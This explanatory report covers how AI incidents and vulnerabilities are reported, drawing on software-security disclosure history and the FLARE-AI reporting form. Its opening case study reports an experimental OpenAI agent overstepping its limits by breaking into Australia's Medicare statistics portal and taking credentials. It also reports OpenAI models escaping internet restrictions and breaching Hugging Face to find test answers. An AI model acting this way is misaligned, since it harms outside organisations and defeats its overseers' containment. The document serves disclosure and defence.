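# Sharing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and tackling AI supply-chain risk, through open communities

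## What is shared, and why silence is costly

AI incident sharing is the practice of passing on reports of failures, attacks and weaknesses in AI systems so that people who can repair a system, or who run a similar one, can act in time. Researchers, companies, public agencies and ordinary users all make such reports. A report may go to the firm that built the system, a neutral body that forwards it, a closed group of members or a public database. The practice also covers the AI supply chain, which consists of the third-party models, datasets, software libraries, tools and services that an AI system depends on. Software security has had such arrangements for decades. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and judged that AI lags decades behind software security.

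### A breach in June, an e-mail in September

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model ran as an agent, so it could browse the web and take actions on its own to complete a task. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) largely reproduces OpenAI's account, which is that the model had difficulty obtaining the figure and then gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs that portal. The model retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. *Albanese calls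 OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) cites the defence minister as saying that the portal held only aggregated data.

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out their contents day by day. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had a written record of it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI e-mailed an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. News of the breach also spread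 slowly within OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister in early September without mentioning the breach, and a colleague later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not yet known of it.

OpenAI discovered the June breach only because of another one. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers download models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. Hugging Face detected it, removed the intruder and told law enforcement. Its public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI began to trace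 the escape in its own systems on 19 July. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the investigation, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison). OpenAI realised that the two companies were dealing with the same attack only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July and began reviewing its older training runs, where it found the Australian breach from June.

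No one has shown that a patient or a Medicare claimant was harmed, but during the 88-day delay the portal stayed online with a weakness that a hostile intruder could also have found, and Services Australia had no reason to search its logs. The June breach came 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If anyone at OpenAI had noticed it at the time, the company would have known that a model in training might work around a barrier to finish a task. It is hard to say whether that would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI has since cut live internet access in these research environments and serves stored copies of web pages instead, which deals with the June case directly. But the July models got out even though they were already supposed to be shut off from the internet. Better monitoring might have caught both breaches. Jose and Thomas add that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed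 incidents in which their own agents got into outside systems, so several companies were running into the same problem at around the same time.

OpenAI broke no general reporting rule by waiting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that notifying authorities was at their own discretion. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

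Partial information can mislead, as the Medicare case shows. From the e-mail of 10 September, Services Australia understood that OpenAI had no evidence of access to credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September and called the incident "low impact". OpenAI's statement ten days later lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Recipients also differ in what they want. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane describes some who prefer a deep analysis first and others who want to know at once. Several governments have since asked for immediate notice. Reporting early is still better, provided that the sender corrects the report as more becomes known.

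### Five words for things that go wrong

People who report AI problems use several terms with overlapping meanings. The definitions below closely follow those of Longpre and colleagues, except that "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning here and "near miss" is an addition.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has occurred | A face-recognition camera regularly fails to register people with certain features as human |
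| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker could exploit | A weakness in Artifactory, a program that stores and fetches software packages, let OpenAI's models reach the internet in July |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | A laboratory gives an agent live internet access without the full set of safeguards |
| Incident | A real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation | An OpenAI model entered the Medicare statistics portal |
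| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | Shortly before that, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. It covers problems with or without an attacker, before or after any harm. Whether something counts as a flaw also depends on somebody's policy, which an outsider may not know. For example, OpenAI's agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey results from a reporting system of the Victorian health department, and the company says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible. Until the department clarifies this, nobody can tell whether the episode counts as an incident.

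The line between near misses and incidents is also blurred. The institute could call the failed attempt on its access controls a near miss, since it did no damage there. But OpenAI had never authorised what its model did, so the attempt was a policy violation and, by the letter of the definition, an incident. A sharing system should accept such a report under either label, because the agent that failed at the institute went on to succeed at the Medicare portal.

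### Safety people and security people

Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The difference they record is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security specialists say "vulnerability." Safety engineers study products that can injure people without anyone intending it, and want to know which conditions cause the injury. Security specialists assume an opponent is looking for a way in, so they need to know how hard the attack is and how many people already know about it.

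These habits came into conflict over a reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose work includes AI policy. The framework gives countries and companies a common set of questions to answer about any AI incident, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO have considered building on it. A post on the OECD's own AI website, *When it comes to AI incidents*, argues that the framework leaves out what security teams need most. It gives the example of a face-recognition camera. If the camera fails to recognise some people as human, a description of the harm helps a great deal. But if burglars learn to alter their faces so that a home security camera misses them, the response depends on how easy the trick is, how widely burglars know of it and whether other cameras contain the same component, none of which the framework covers.

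Without those facts a security team cannot decide when to publish. A public warning helps defenders if attackers already know of a weakness, but if hardly anyone knows, it makes sense to keep quiet until a fix is ready. The post is equally critical of security staff who make the opposite error and demand detailed attack records for a robot accident or a human rights complaint that involved no attacker. It proposes extra questions for security incidents only, and a clear way to move a case from one track to the other when an apparent accident reveals a weakness.

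The Medicare breach needed both tracks because Services Australia had to fix the weakness in the portal and OpenAI had to fix the behaviour of the model. An intruder had entered a computer system, although there was no malicious attacker. The e-mail of 10 September called it a "security vulnerability", and the agency treated it as one. On 19 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that nobody had, because the first effort had gone into handling a cyber incident. The "low" rating makes sense as a judgement about the data in the portal, but it didn't cover what alarmed the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who told reporters that the agent had met blocks and found a way around them.

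### The parts of an AI system

Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, points out that an AI agent is a stack of software, and the model is one layer of it. The other layers include the program that gives the model tasks and carries out its actions, the closed environment it runs in, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the controls on data. Different organisations often make these layers, and each may also be used in many other products.

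An invented example, which later sections also use, shows how this works. A small firm, the vendor, sells a hiring assistant to 200 employers. The assistant reads CVs, scores every applicant and proposes a shortlist. The vendor downloaded the underlying model from a larger firm, the model developer, which offers it to anyone. The vendor then trained the model further on records of past hiring decisions. Much of the remaining code comes from open-source libraries, packages of code that anyone may use and that volunteers often maintain.

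| Part | In the hiring assistant | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Model: a large file of numbers that turns input into output | The downloaded model, after further training | The model developer for the original, the vendor for its own copy |
| Training data: the examples from which the model learned | The developer's text collection and the vendor's hiring records | Whoever assembled each set |
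| Libraries: ready-made code | Packages that turn CV files into text and run the model | The volunteers, after which the vendor must install the new version |
| Tools: outside services that the system can use | A calendar service that books interviews | The company that runs the service |
| Surrounding software: instructions, filters, screens and logs | The scoring page that recruiters see | The vendor |
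| Operator: the organisation that puts the system to use | Each employer, which decides how much weight a score carries | The employer |

Suppose an applicant finds a phrase that raises any CV's score. If the cause is in the vendor's scoring page, the vendor can fix it for all 200 employers. If the cause is in the original model, the phrase may also work on every product other firms have built from that model. The vendor has no list of those firms, and the model developer may not have one either, since anyone can download the model. Publishing a corrected version doesn't fix the copies already in use.

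Longpre and colleagues describe universal flaws, which can affect many general-purpose AI systems at once. They found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors, so a person who discovers such a flaw has to notify every company separately. The Artifactory weakness is a comparable case in ordinary software. OpenAI reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and JFrog fixed it. Hugging Face's published account of the attack had not named Artifactory, so its readers could not have known to check whether they used it.

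### From report to lesson

Sharing systems differ a good deal but follow the same steps. Somebody who notices a problem sends a report. The recipient triages it, which means deciding whether the report is valid, how serious the problem is and who should handle it. Everyone else the problem affects is then notified. For the hiring assistant, that could mean the vendor, the model developer and other firms that use the same model. Whoever controls the faulty part fixes it or takes it out of service. After users have had time to install the fix, the parties publish an account, and developers elsewhere check their own systems for the same fault. This process, in which the affected developers hear first and the public later, is called coordinated disclosure.

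In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the breach and the public announcement, and nobody sent a report for the first 83. The remaining steps took two weeks. On 18 September, government staff worried that OpenAI might publish before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to say nothing in public without mutual agreement. Learning is the step most often missed because, as Red Hat observes, companies have investigated AI security incidents internally and kept the findings to themselves. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes draft rules for exchanging such findings in confidence, written by an industry group that formed after the Hugging Face breach.

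## What software security learned about disclosure

The software security field built its institutions for coordinated disclosure one at a time between 1988 and the 2010s, mostly in response to particular failures. People in the field still disagree about how long a vulnerability should stay secret.

### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began to spread across the internet. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that only about 60,000 were connected at the time.

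Programmers at several universities analysed the worm independently, with no established way to share their findings. The network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM. For 72 hours, two computer scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, checked other people's fixes and relayed them by hand.

Twelve days after the worm appeared, DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University agreed to set up a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at the university's Software Engineering Institute. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could employ experts on every kind of machine, so the centre would maintain and coordinate a network of contacts. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *CERT* (1990), the greatest difficulty in an emergency is often more a problem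 of communication between sites than a technical one.

CERT also began taking reports of newly found vulnerabilities. It confirmed each one, alerted the vendor (the maker of the software) and published the details once a fix existed. Other teams soon formed on the same model, and in 1990 they gained an umbrella body, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, told Communications of the ACM that many teams were better than one because nobody would have trusted a single team enough.

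### Full publication against private notice

CERT at first published nothing about a vulnerability until the vendor had a fix, so a vendor that did nothing faced no consequences. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, recalls that many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. In November 1993, Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list, where anyone could publish a vulnerability whether or not the vendor had responded. Supporters called this full disclosure.

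The dispute peaked in the autumn of 2001, after several worms had caused enormous damage over the previous year. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers who published step-by-step attack instructions. He noted that each of the worms used a vulnerability for which such instructions were widely available, and that some reused the published code and file names. He argued that administrators didn't need the instructions, because a patch or workaround protects a system whether or not its owner understands the attack. He also argued that the publicity had not persuaded people to protect themselves. Vendors had released some of the patches as much as a year before the worms struck, but few users had installed them.

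Schneier replied that if attackers have found a vulnerability on their own, secrecy keeps only the defenders from learning about it. An article from USENIX (1999) had similarly argued two years earlier that whatever one person finds, somebody else has probably found or will find. Schneier added that vendors tended to dismiss vague warnings as theoretical but took a problem seriously when they saw working code, which also let outsiders check whether the patch worked.

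He also offered a way to compare the two policies. Imagine a graph of how much danger a vulnerability poses on each day of its life. The danger rises as more people learn of it, jumps when someone writes an automatic attack tool, and falls as users install the patch. The total harm to be expected corresponds to the area under that curve, which Schneier called the window of exposure:

exposure = ∫ danger(t) dt

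Secrecy keeps the risk of attack low but may let it last for years. Publication raises the risk sharply and, if all goes well, brings it down sooner. Which approach carries less total risk over time depends on how soon attackers would find the weakness unaided, how much publicity speeds up the vendor's fix, and how quickly users install it. Culp's evidence concerned users who were slow to install patches, while Schneier was complaining about vendors who were slow to produce them, so both could be right about the facts.

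In practice the two sides were closer than their language suggests. Schneier wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice, and he thought it irresponsible to hand out attack tools that anyone could run. By then CERT had adopted a 45-day limit. They still disagreed over whether to publish working details at all, and whether the vendor or the finder should control the disclosure date.

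### Common names, scores and procedures

By the late 1990s, security companies each had their own names for the same vulnerabilities, so an administrator with two warnings could not easily tell whether they described the same problem. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier made up of a year and a number. Each identifier has a record with a short description, the affected product and versions, and links to further information. Many vendors and other organisations are also authorised to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in their own area.

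Administrators then needed to know which of thousands of vulnerabilities to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005 and which FIRST maintains, rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 shows the reasoning most clearly. An assessor first judges how badly an attack would damage confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), with 0.56 for high damage, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. Four further numbers describe how easy the attack is. Where the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is:

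impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

ease = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user action

score = impact + ease, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

Suppose a simple attack does high damage in all three respects and needs neither an account nor any action by a user. If it can be carried out over the internet, its impact is 5.87, its ease is 3.89 and its score is 9.8 (critical). If the attacker must physically handle the machine, the access number drops from 0.85 to 0.2 and the score drops to 6.8 (medium). Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced this arithmetic with a ranking of combinations by experts. In both versions, the basic score measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is, so a vulnerability scored 6.8 that criminals are already using can be more urgent than one scored 9.8 that nobody has exploited.

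Many companies still had no procedure for handling vulnerability reports. In 2002, most vendors lacked even an e-mail address for receiving them. Two international standards eventually set out what a company should do. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a company receives a report, keeps the finder informed and publishes an advisory. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers the internal work of confirming the problem, finding its cause, and testing and releasing a fix.

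Bug bounties, which are payments for valid reports, gave finders a reason to use those channels. Netscape offered them for its web browser in 1995, and they became common after Google started its own programmes in 2010. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run them for others, including AI developers. Bounties attract people who might otherwise sell a vulnerability to an attacker or not bother to report it. But the vendor sets the terms, and if it pays finders on condition that they keep quiet, nobody else can learn from the report. Google's *Expanding Transparency* instead commits the company to automatically publishing reports that it receives from December 2026 onwards and that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers can remain anonymous and propose cuts.

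### One vulnerability from report to advisory

A vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging library that a great many programs use, went through the whole process in 2021. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. On 24 November, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, told them privately that an outsider could take over a program by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

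Two days after the report, Apache confirmed the problem and reserved an identifier, CVE-2021-44228. Reserving a number early lets everyone involved refer to the vulnerability before any details are published in the public record. The volunteers wrote and tested a fix under an embargo, an agreed period of silence. They worked in a public code repository, as open-source projects usually do, so an attentive outsider could have inferred that something was wrong.

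The embargo lasted about two weeks. On 8 December, Chen warned Apache that people were discussing the vulnerability online, and the next day someone posted a working attack. Apache released version 2.15.0 on 10 December with a public advisory, which listed the affected versions and gave the highest possible severity score, 10. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks from as early as 1 December, so at least one attacker had known about the vulnerability during the embargo. The patch was also incomplete, and Apache issued a second vulnerability identifier and another release within days.

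Each vendor that used Log4j then had to install the new version in its own products. The identifier and the version numbers helped vendors find the affected products, because software could scan for them.

### What publication does to vendors and attackers

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the claim that vendors delay patches unless someone makes a vulnerability public. They combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and measured how long vendors took to release a patch. Publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one in the next short period (the hazard rate). If that chance stayed the same from day to day, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

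The effect of public disclosure on how quickly vendors patch vulnerabilities is hard to isolate because vulnerabilities weren't made public or kept private at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reexamined data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had shared. In the raw figures, public vulnerabilities went unpatched for longer than private ones. The post's likely explanation is that finders reported the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately, and vendors fix dangerous ones first. A fair comparison therefore has to account for severity.

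The post's reanalysis found that patches took about 35% longer under private notice, or 63% longer in a revised model. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the models fit the data poorly and the post seems to misinterpret the first one. In a model of this type, the positive coefficient for private notice means that patches came sooner. On that reading, private notice was associated with faster patches in 2001 and slower ones by 2003, for vulnerabilities of average severity. The reanalysis therefore does not firmly support the 2010 estimate, which leaves "two and a half times" as the best single figure from one period.

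Later work suggests that pressure from legislation, as well as publicity, leads vendors to release patches faster. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found this effect in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, where they modelled patch times using data from US government databases and vendors' websites.

There is also evidence for Culp's claim that publication helps attackers. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on vulnerabilities that their finders published at once with attacks on those that went through limited disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE's business blog. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached a larger share of the firms, but they also ended sooner,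 and the total number of attacks was about the same.

Both sides of the 2001 dispute can find some support in these findings. Mitra and Ransbotham think the attacks ended earlier because defenders had put protections in place faster, which is plausible, though they inferred it from the attackers' behaviour. Equal numbers of attacks may not have done equal harm, because an alert records only an attempt, and an attempt in the first week meets more unprotected systems than one a few months later. Full disclosure also had a larger effect when many vulnerabilities came out at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

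A patch can also reveal a vulnerability, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a vulnerability that had not been public, then gradually declined. They also found that attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly over time, as Schneier would have expected, and fell quickly after publication.

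Together, these studies support keeping a vulnerability private for a fixed period. Immediate publication gives attackers a head start, while an open-ended embargo removes the pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw even as more people learn of it. The studies provide little evidence on how long the private period should be, and they all rely on data from before language models could find vulnerabilities.

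### Fixed deadlines

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Arora, Telang and Xu, offers a theoretical argument for a deadline as well. It models a public body that decides how long to protect a vendor from publication of a vulnerability, and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the losses when attackers harm its customers, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. The public body can correct this by shortening the protected period. In the model, extra time also does not always lead to a better patch.

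Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for serious vulnerabilities in widely used software since 2014, made the 90-day deadline well known. It applied the deadline to every vendor, including Google. Security Magazine reported that when Project Zero revised its policy in 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the vulnerabilities within the deadline. This shows that 90 days was feasible for the large vendors that Project Zero mostly deals with, though it doesn't prove that the deadline caused the fixes.

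The team has changed the details several times, partly to give users time to install a patch before attackers can read how the vulnerability works.

| In force from | Date on which Project Zero publishes the technical details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | When the vendor releases a fix, or after 90 days if there is none |
| 2020 | After 90 days, even if the fix came earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after the fix if the vendor met the 90-day deadline, otherwise after 90 days |
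| November 2026 | After 90 days, fixed or not |
| 2 February 2027 | After 60 days, fixed or not |
| 3 January 2028 | After 30 days, fixed or not |

In a further experiment, Project Zero began announcing the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of sending a report, without technical details (Willis, 2025). This was meant to help companies that build on other people's software plan for updates, because they often learn of a fix late and then still need time to include it in their own products.

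The shorter deadlines are a response to AI. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons. Language models make it more likely that several people will find the same vulnerability during an embargo, which strengthens the full-disclosure camp's old argument. They also help attackers turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately, so 30 days of silence after a fix no longer protects users much. Vendors objected that a sudden change would expose unfixed products, and that a harsh deadline might make them fix the bugs Project Zero reports before more dangerous ones reported by others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* adds their warning that some vendors might stop trying. The gradual timetable partly addresses the first objection but not the others.

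Anthropic is shortening its deadlines too, but it will set them by severity. Punto Informatico's *Dettagli sulle vulnerabilità dopo 30 giorni per colpa dell'AI* reports that from 1 January 2027 the company will allow 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. Project Zero refuses to set deadlines by severity because attackers are no more likely to find a severe vulnerability than a mild one. That is true, but a severe one does more harm when they find it, which seems a good reason to want it fixed first. Short deadlines work only if the vendor has people to do the repairs. In IT Pro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will burn out and give up. The danger is real for the volunteers behind many open-source libraries, because publicizing a vulnerability doesn't give a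 project more people to fix it.

### Sharing within a closed group

Vulnerabilities should eventually be made public because every user needs the patch, but much other security information should not be. For example, a bank that has fought off an intruder may be glad to tell other banks which addresses the attack came from, but not want its customers or the intruder to know. Scherlis recalled that CERT's founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they would not make public.

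Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive that encouraged the industries running critical infrastructure to share what they knew about threats. Financial firms launched theirs in 1999, and other sectors followed, including electricity and health care. An ISAC member that sees an attack reports it to the centre, whose analysts can remove the member's name, compare the report with others and warn the rest of the group. Members in one sector tend to use similar systems and face the same criminals, so a warning from one is often useful to the others.

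Recipients also need to know whom they may tell. A British government centre devised the Traffic Light Protocol in the early 2000s for this purpose, and FIRST publishes the current version, from 2022. The sender of a message marks it with one of these labels:

| Label | How far the message may travel |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
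| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but no public channel |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The label determines whether a recipient can warn its customers. Suppose the vendor of the hiring assistant receives a warning that the model it downloaded contains a hidden fault. Under AMBER, it could tell the 200 employers who use the product. Under AMBER+STRICT, it could repair its own copy but would need the sender's permission to tell any employer why the scores had changed.

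The protocol is a convention, and its label does not by itself make a breach unlawful. It works because a member who leaks will probably receive less information in future. For the same reason, such groups stay fairly small and selective, and outsiders miss the warnings. Schneier objected to this exclusion in 2001, when CERT was giving paying subscribers immediate access to vulnerabilities that the public would learn of 45 days later. An exchange can reduce the problem by publishing a version without identifying details once the danger has passed, but this takes extra work.

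### CVE in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the closed exchanges, CVE is open to everyone, but it has depended on one government for funding. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run it came within hours of lapsing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the funding by 11 months, as Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reported on the day of the deadline. Existing identifiers would have survived a lapse, but vendors, researchers and scanning software could have lost their agreed source of new ones.

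CISA has since agreed to keep paying MITRE. ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* notes that even the CVE programme's board did not know the terms of the new contract. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) reports on a proposal to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill. That would make the programme harder to drop by accident, though it would still depend on the US government.

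The programme is also growing faster than its quality controls. *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (SC Media, 2026) cites a 263% increase in submissions between 2020 and 2025, and more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by 18 September, partly because AI models now find vulnerabilities. CISA's September plan proposes to judge the programme by its governance, range of participating organisations, technical systems and record content. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical. They noted that CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring progress, and that the plan did not deal with software identifiers, the standard names that let a computer match a vulnerability to the products on a network.

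Much of that matching has fallen to another American body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its National Vulnerability Database takes CVE records and adds severity scores and standard product names. A record without these additions is still public, but a company's scanning software may fail to connect it with anything the company owns. The institute's analysts fell badly behind in early 2024, and a year later it said the backlog was still growing. Submissions have risen since then, adding to the analysts' work.

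### What these systems take for granted

A CVE record begins with a named product and a version. The experts' complaint about identifiers shows that names cause trouble even for ordinary software, and AI products are harder to identify. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. They found that developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. In the Medicare case, the model was experimental and OpenAI never released it, so there was no public product to name.

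Coordinated disclosure also relies on the vendor being able to reproduce the fault. Apache's volunteers could send Log4j the same line of text and see it fail every time, but a language model may give different answers to the same request. If it goes wrong in three attempts out of a hundred, an engineer who tries twice will probably see no failure and may close the report. The finder would have to report how many times they tried the request and how many times it failed, as well as the request itself.

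The last assumption behind these systems is that developers will patch the flaw and can then tell users in the advisory which version is safe. The developer of a flawed AI model may instead retrain it, add a filter or restrict what it can do. These changes might make the bad behaviour rarer without ending it, and retraining can introduce new faults. If the hiring assistant gave unfairly low scores to some applicants, the vendor could adjust the model, but would then have to test it on thousands of job applications to learn how much had changed.

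## What an AI report contains and how it is classified

People who report AI flaws often cannot fully identify the system or reliably reproduce the fault. The organisations that receive these reports have not agreed on what a report should include.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

The survey by Longpre and colleagues, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 12 reporting systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run four of them. The others belong to security bodies such as CERT and CISA, to public registries and to organisations such as Mozilla and the OECD. For each system, the researchers recorded which problems it covered, what information the reporter had to give and what happened after submission. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers who receive reports and security researchers who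 send them.

The first of five problems identified is that the channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even more did not know about coordinators such as CERT. Researchers also found the terms unclear. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, while 9 offer a route to public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations.

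Someone who finds a reporting channel may still not know whether it covers their problem. Google, for example, defines four categories of attack that use written prompts, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three. The reporting systems also sort harms under different headings, so a reporter can't simply copy an answer from one form to another.

The amount of information they collect varies just as widely. OpenAI's bug bounty form has 7 fields, and MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems has 53. Long forms help the staff who triage reports but discourage people from reporting. A longer form does not always collect more kinds of information. The OECD's framework covers 21 kinds in 29 fields, while MITRE's covers 19 in 53. Recipients told the researchers that they urgently need to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, but only CERT and Google ask.

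Even where coordination exists, it is weak because the organisations that forward reports have no common machine-readable format. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a person who wants to warn a dozen developers may need a day or more to fill in all the forms. The last of the five problems is that only one of the 12 systems provides guidance on material that is illegal to possess, even as evidence.

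The researchers chose these systems because they were prominent, so the typical AI company probably does worse. Longpre and colleagues cite a separate study of AI vendors' policies, which found that many vendors had no clearly defined disclosure channel.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

FLARE-AI is the open-source web form that the same researchers built in response. It accepts any flaw in any general-purpose AI system and opens with three yes/no questions:

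1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. The other two answers determine the type of report, so the reporter doesn't need to know the field's vocabulary.

| | Someone could misuse it | Misuse is not a concern |
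|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The question about harm is narrower than the researchers' definition of an incident, which also covers policy violations. Nobody has shown that the Medicare breach harmed anyone, so OpenAI could have answered "no", which would have classified the intrusion as a vulnerability rather than an incident.

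The form requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Reports can be anonymous, so the identifier need not reveal a name. The form has up to 30 fields, most of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. For instance, questions about an attacker's aims and resources appear only if the reporter thinks misuse is possible. Choosing a product brings up links to its developer's usage policies, and choosing a broad type of harm opens a list of narrower ones.

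Several details of the form came from the consultation. Reporters can answer "unknown" when they can't tell which model they were using. The heading "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because it seemed to accuse the reporter of wrongdoing. The form rates severity separately for individuals and for society, after academic researchers pointed out that a chatbot flattering its users might do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions.

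The finished report is a file in JSON, a common text format that labels each piece of information so that a program can sort and forward the report. A richer version links the labels to shared definitions. FLARE-AI can also convert reports into the formats that CERT and other recipients use.

This works only if reporters put the right facts in the right fields. The paper includes a sample report by a researcher who extracted internal numbers from OpenAI models. The report's description mentions ada and babbage, but its system field lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a search by model would miss the other two. That field also begins with "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three access routes that developers had asked to keep separate.

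Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or choose from recipients the site suggests. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. When Zhu and colleagues launched it on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take part. It can send reports to CERT's coordination platform, where staff can review them, contact the affected companies and issue CVE identifiers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

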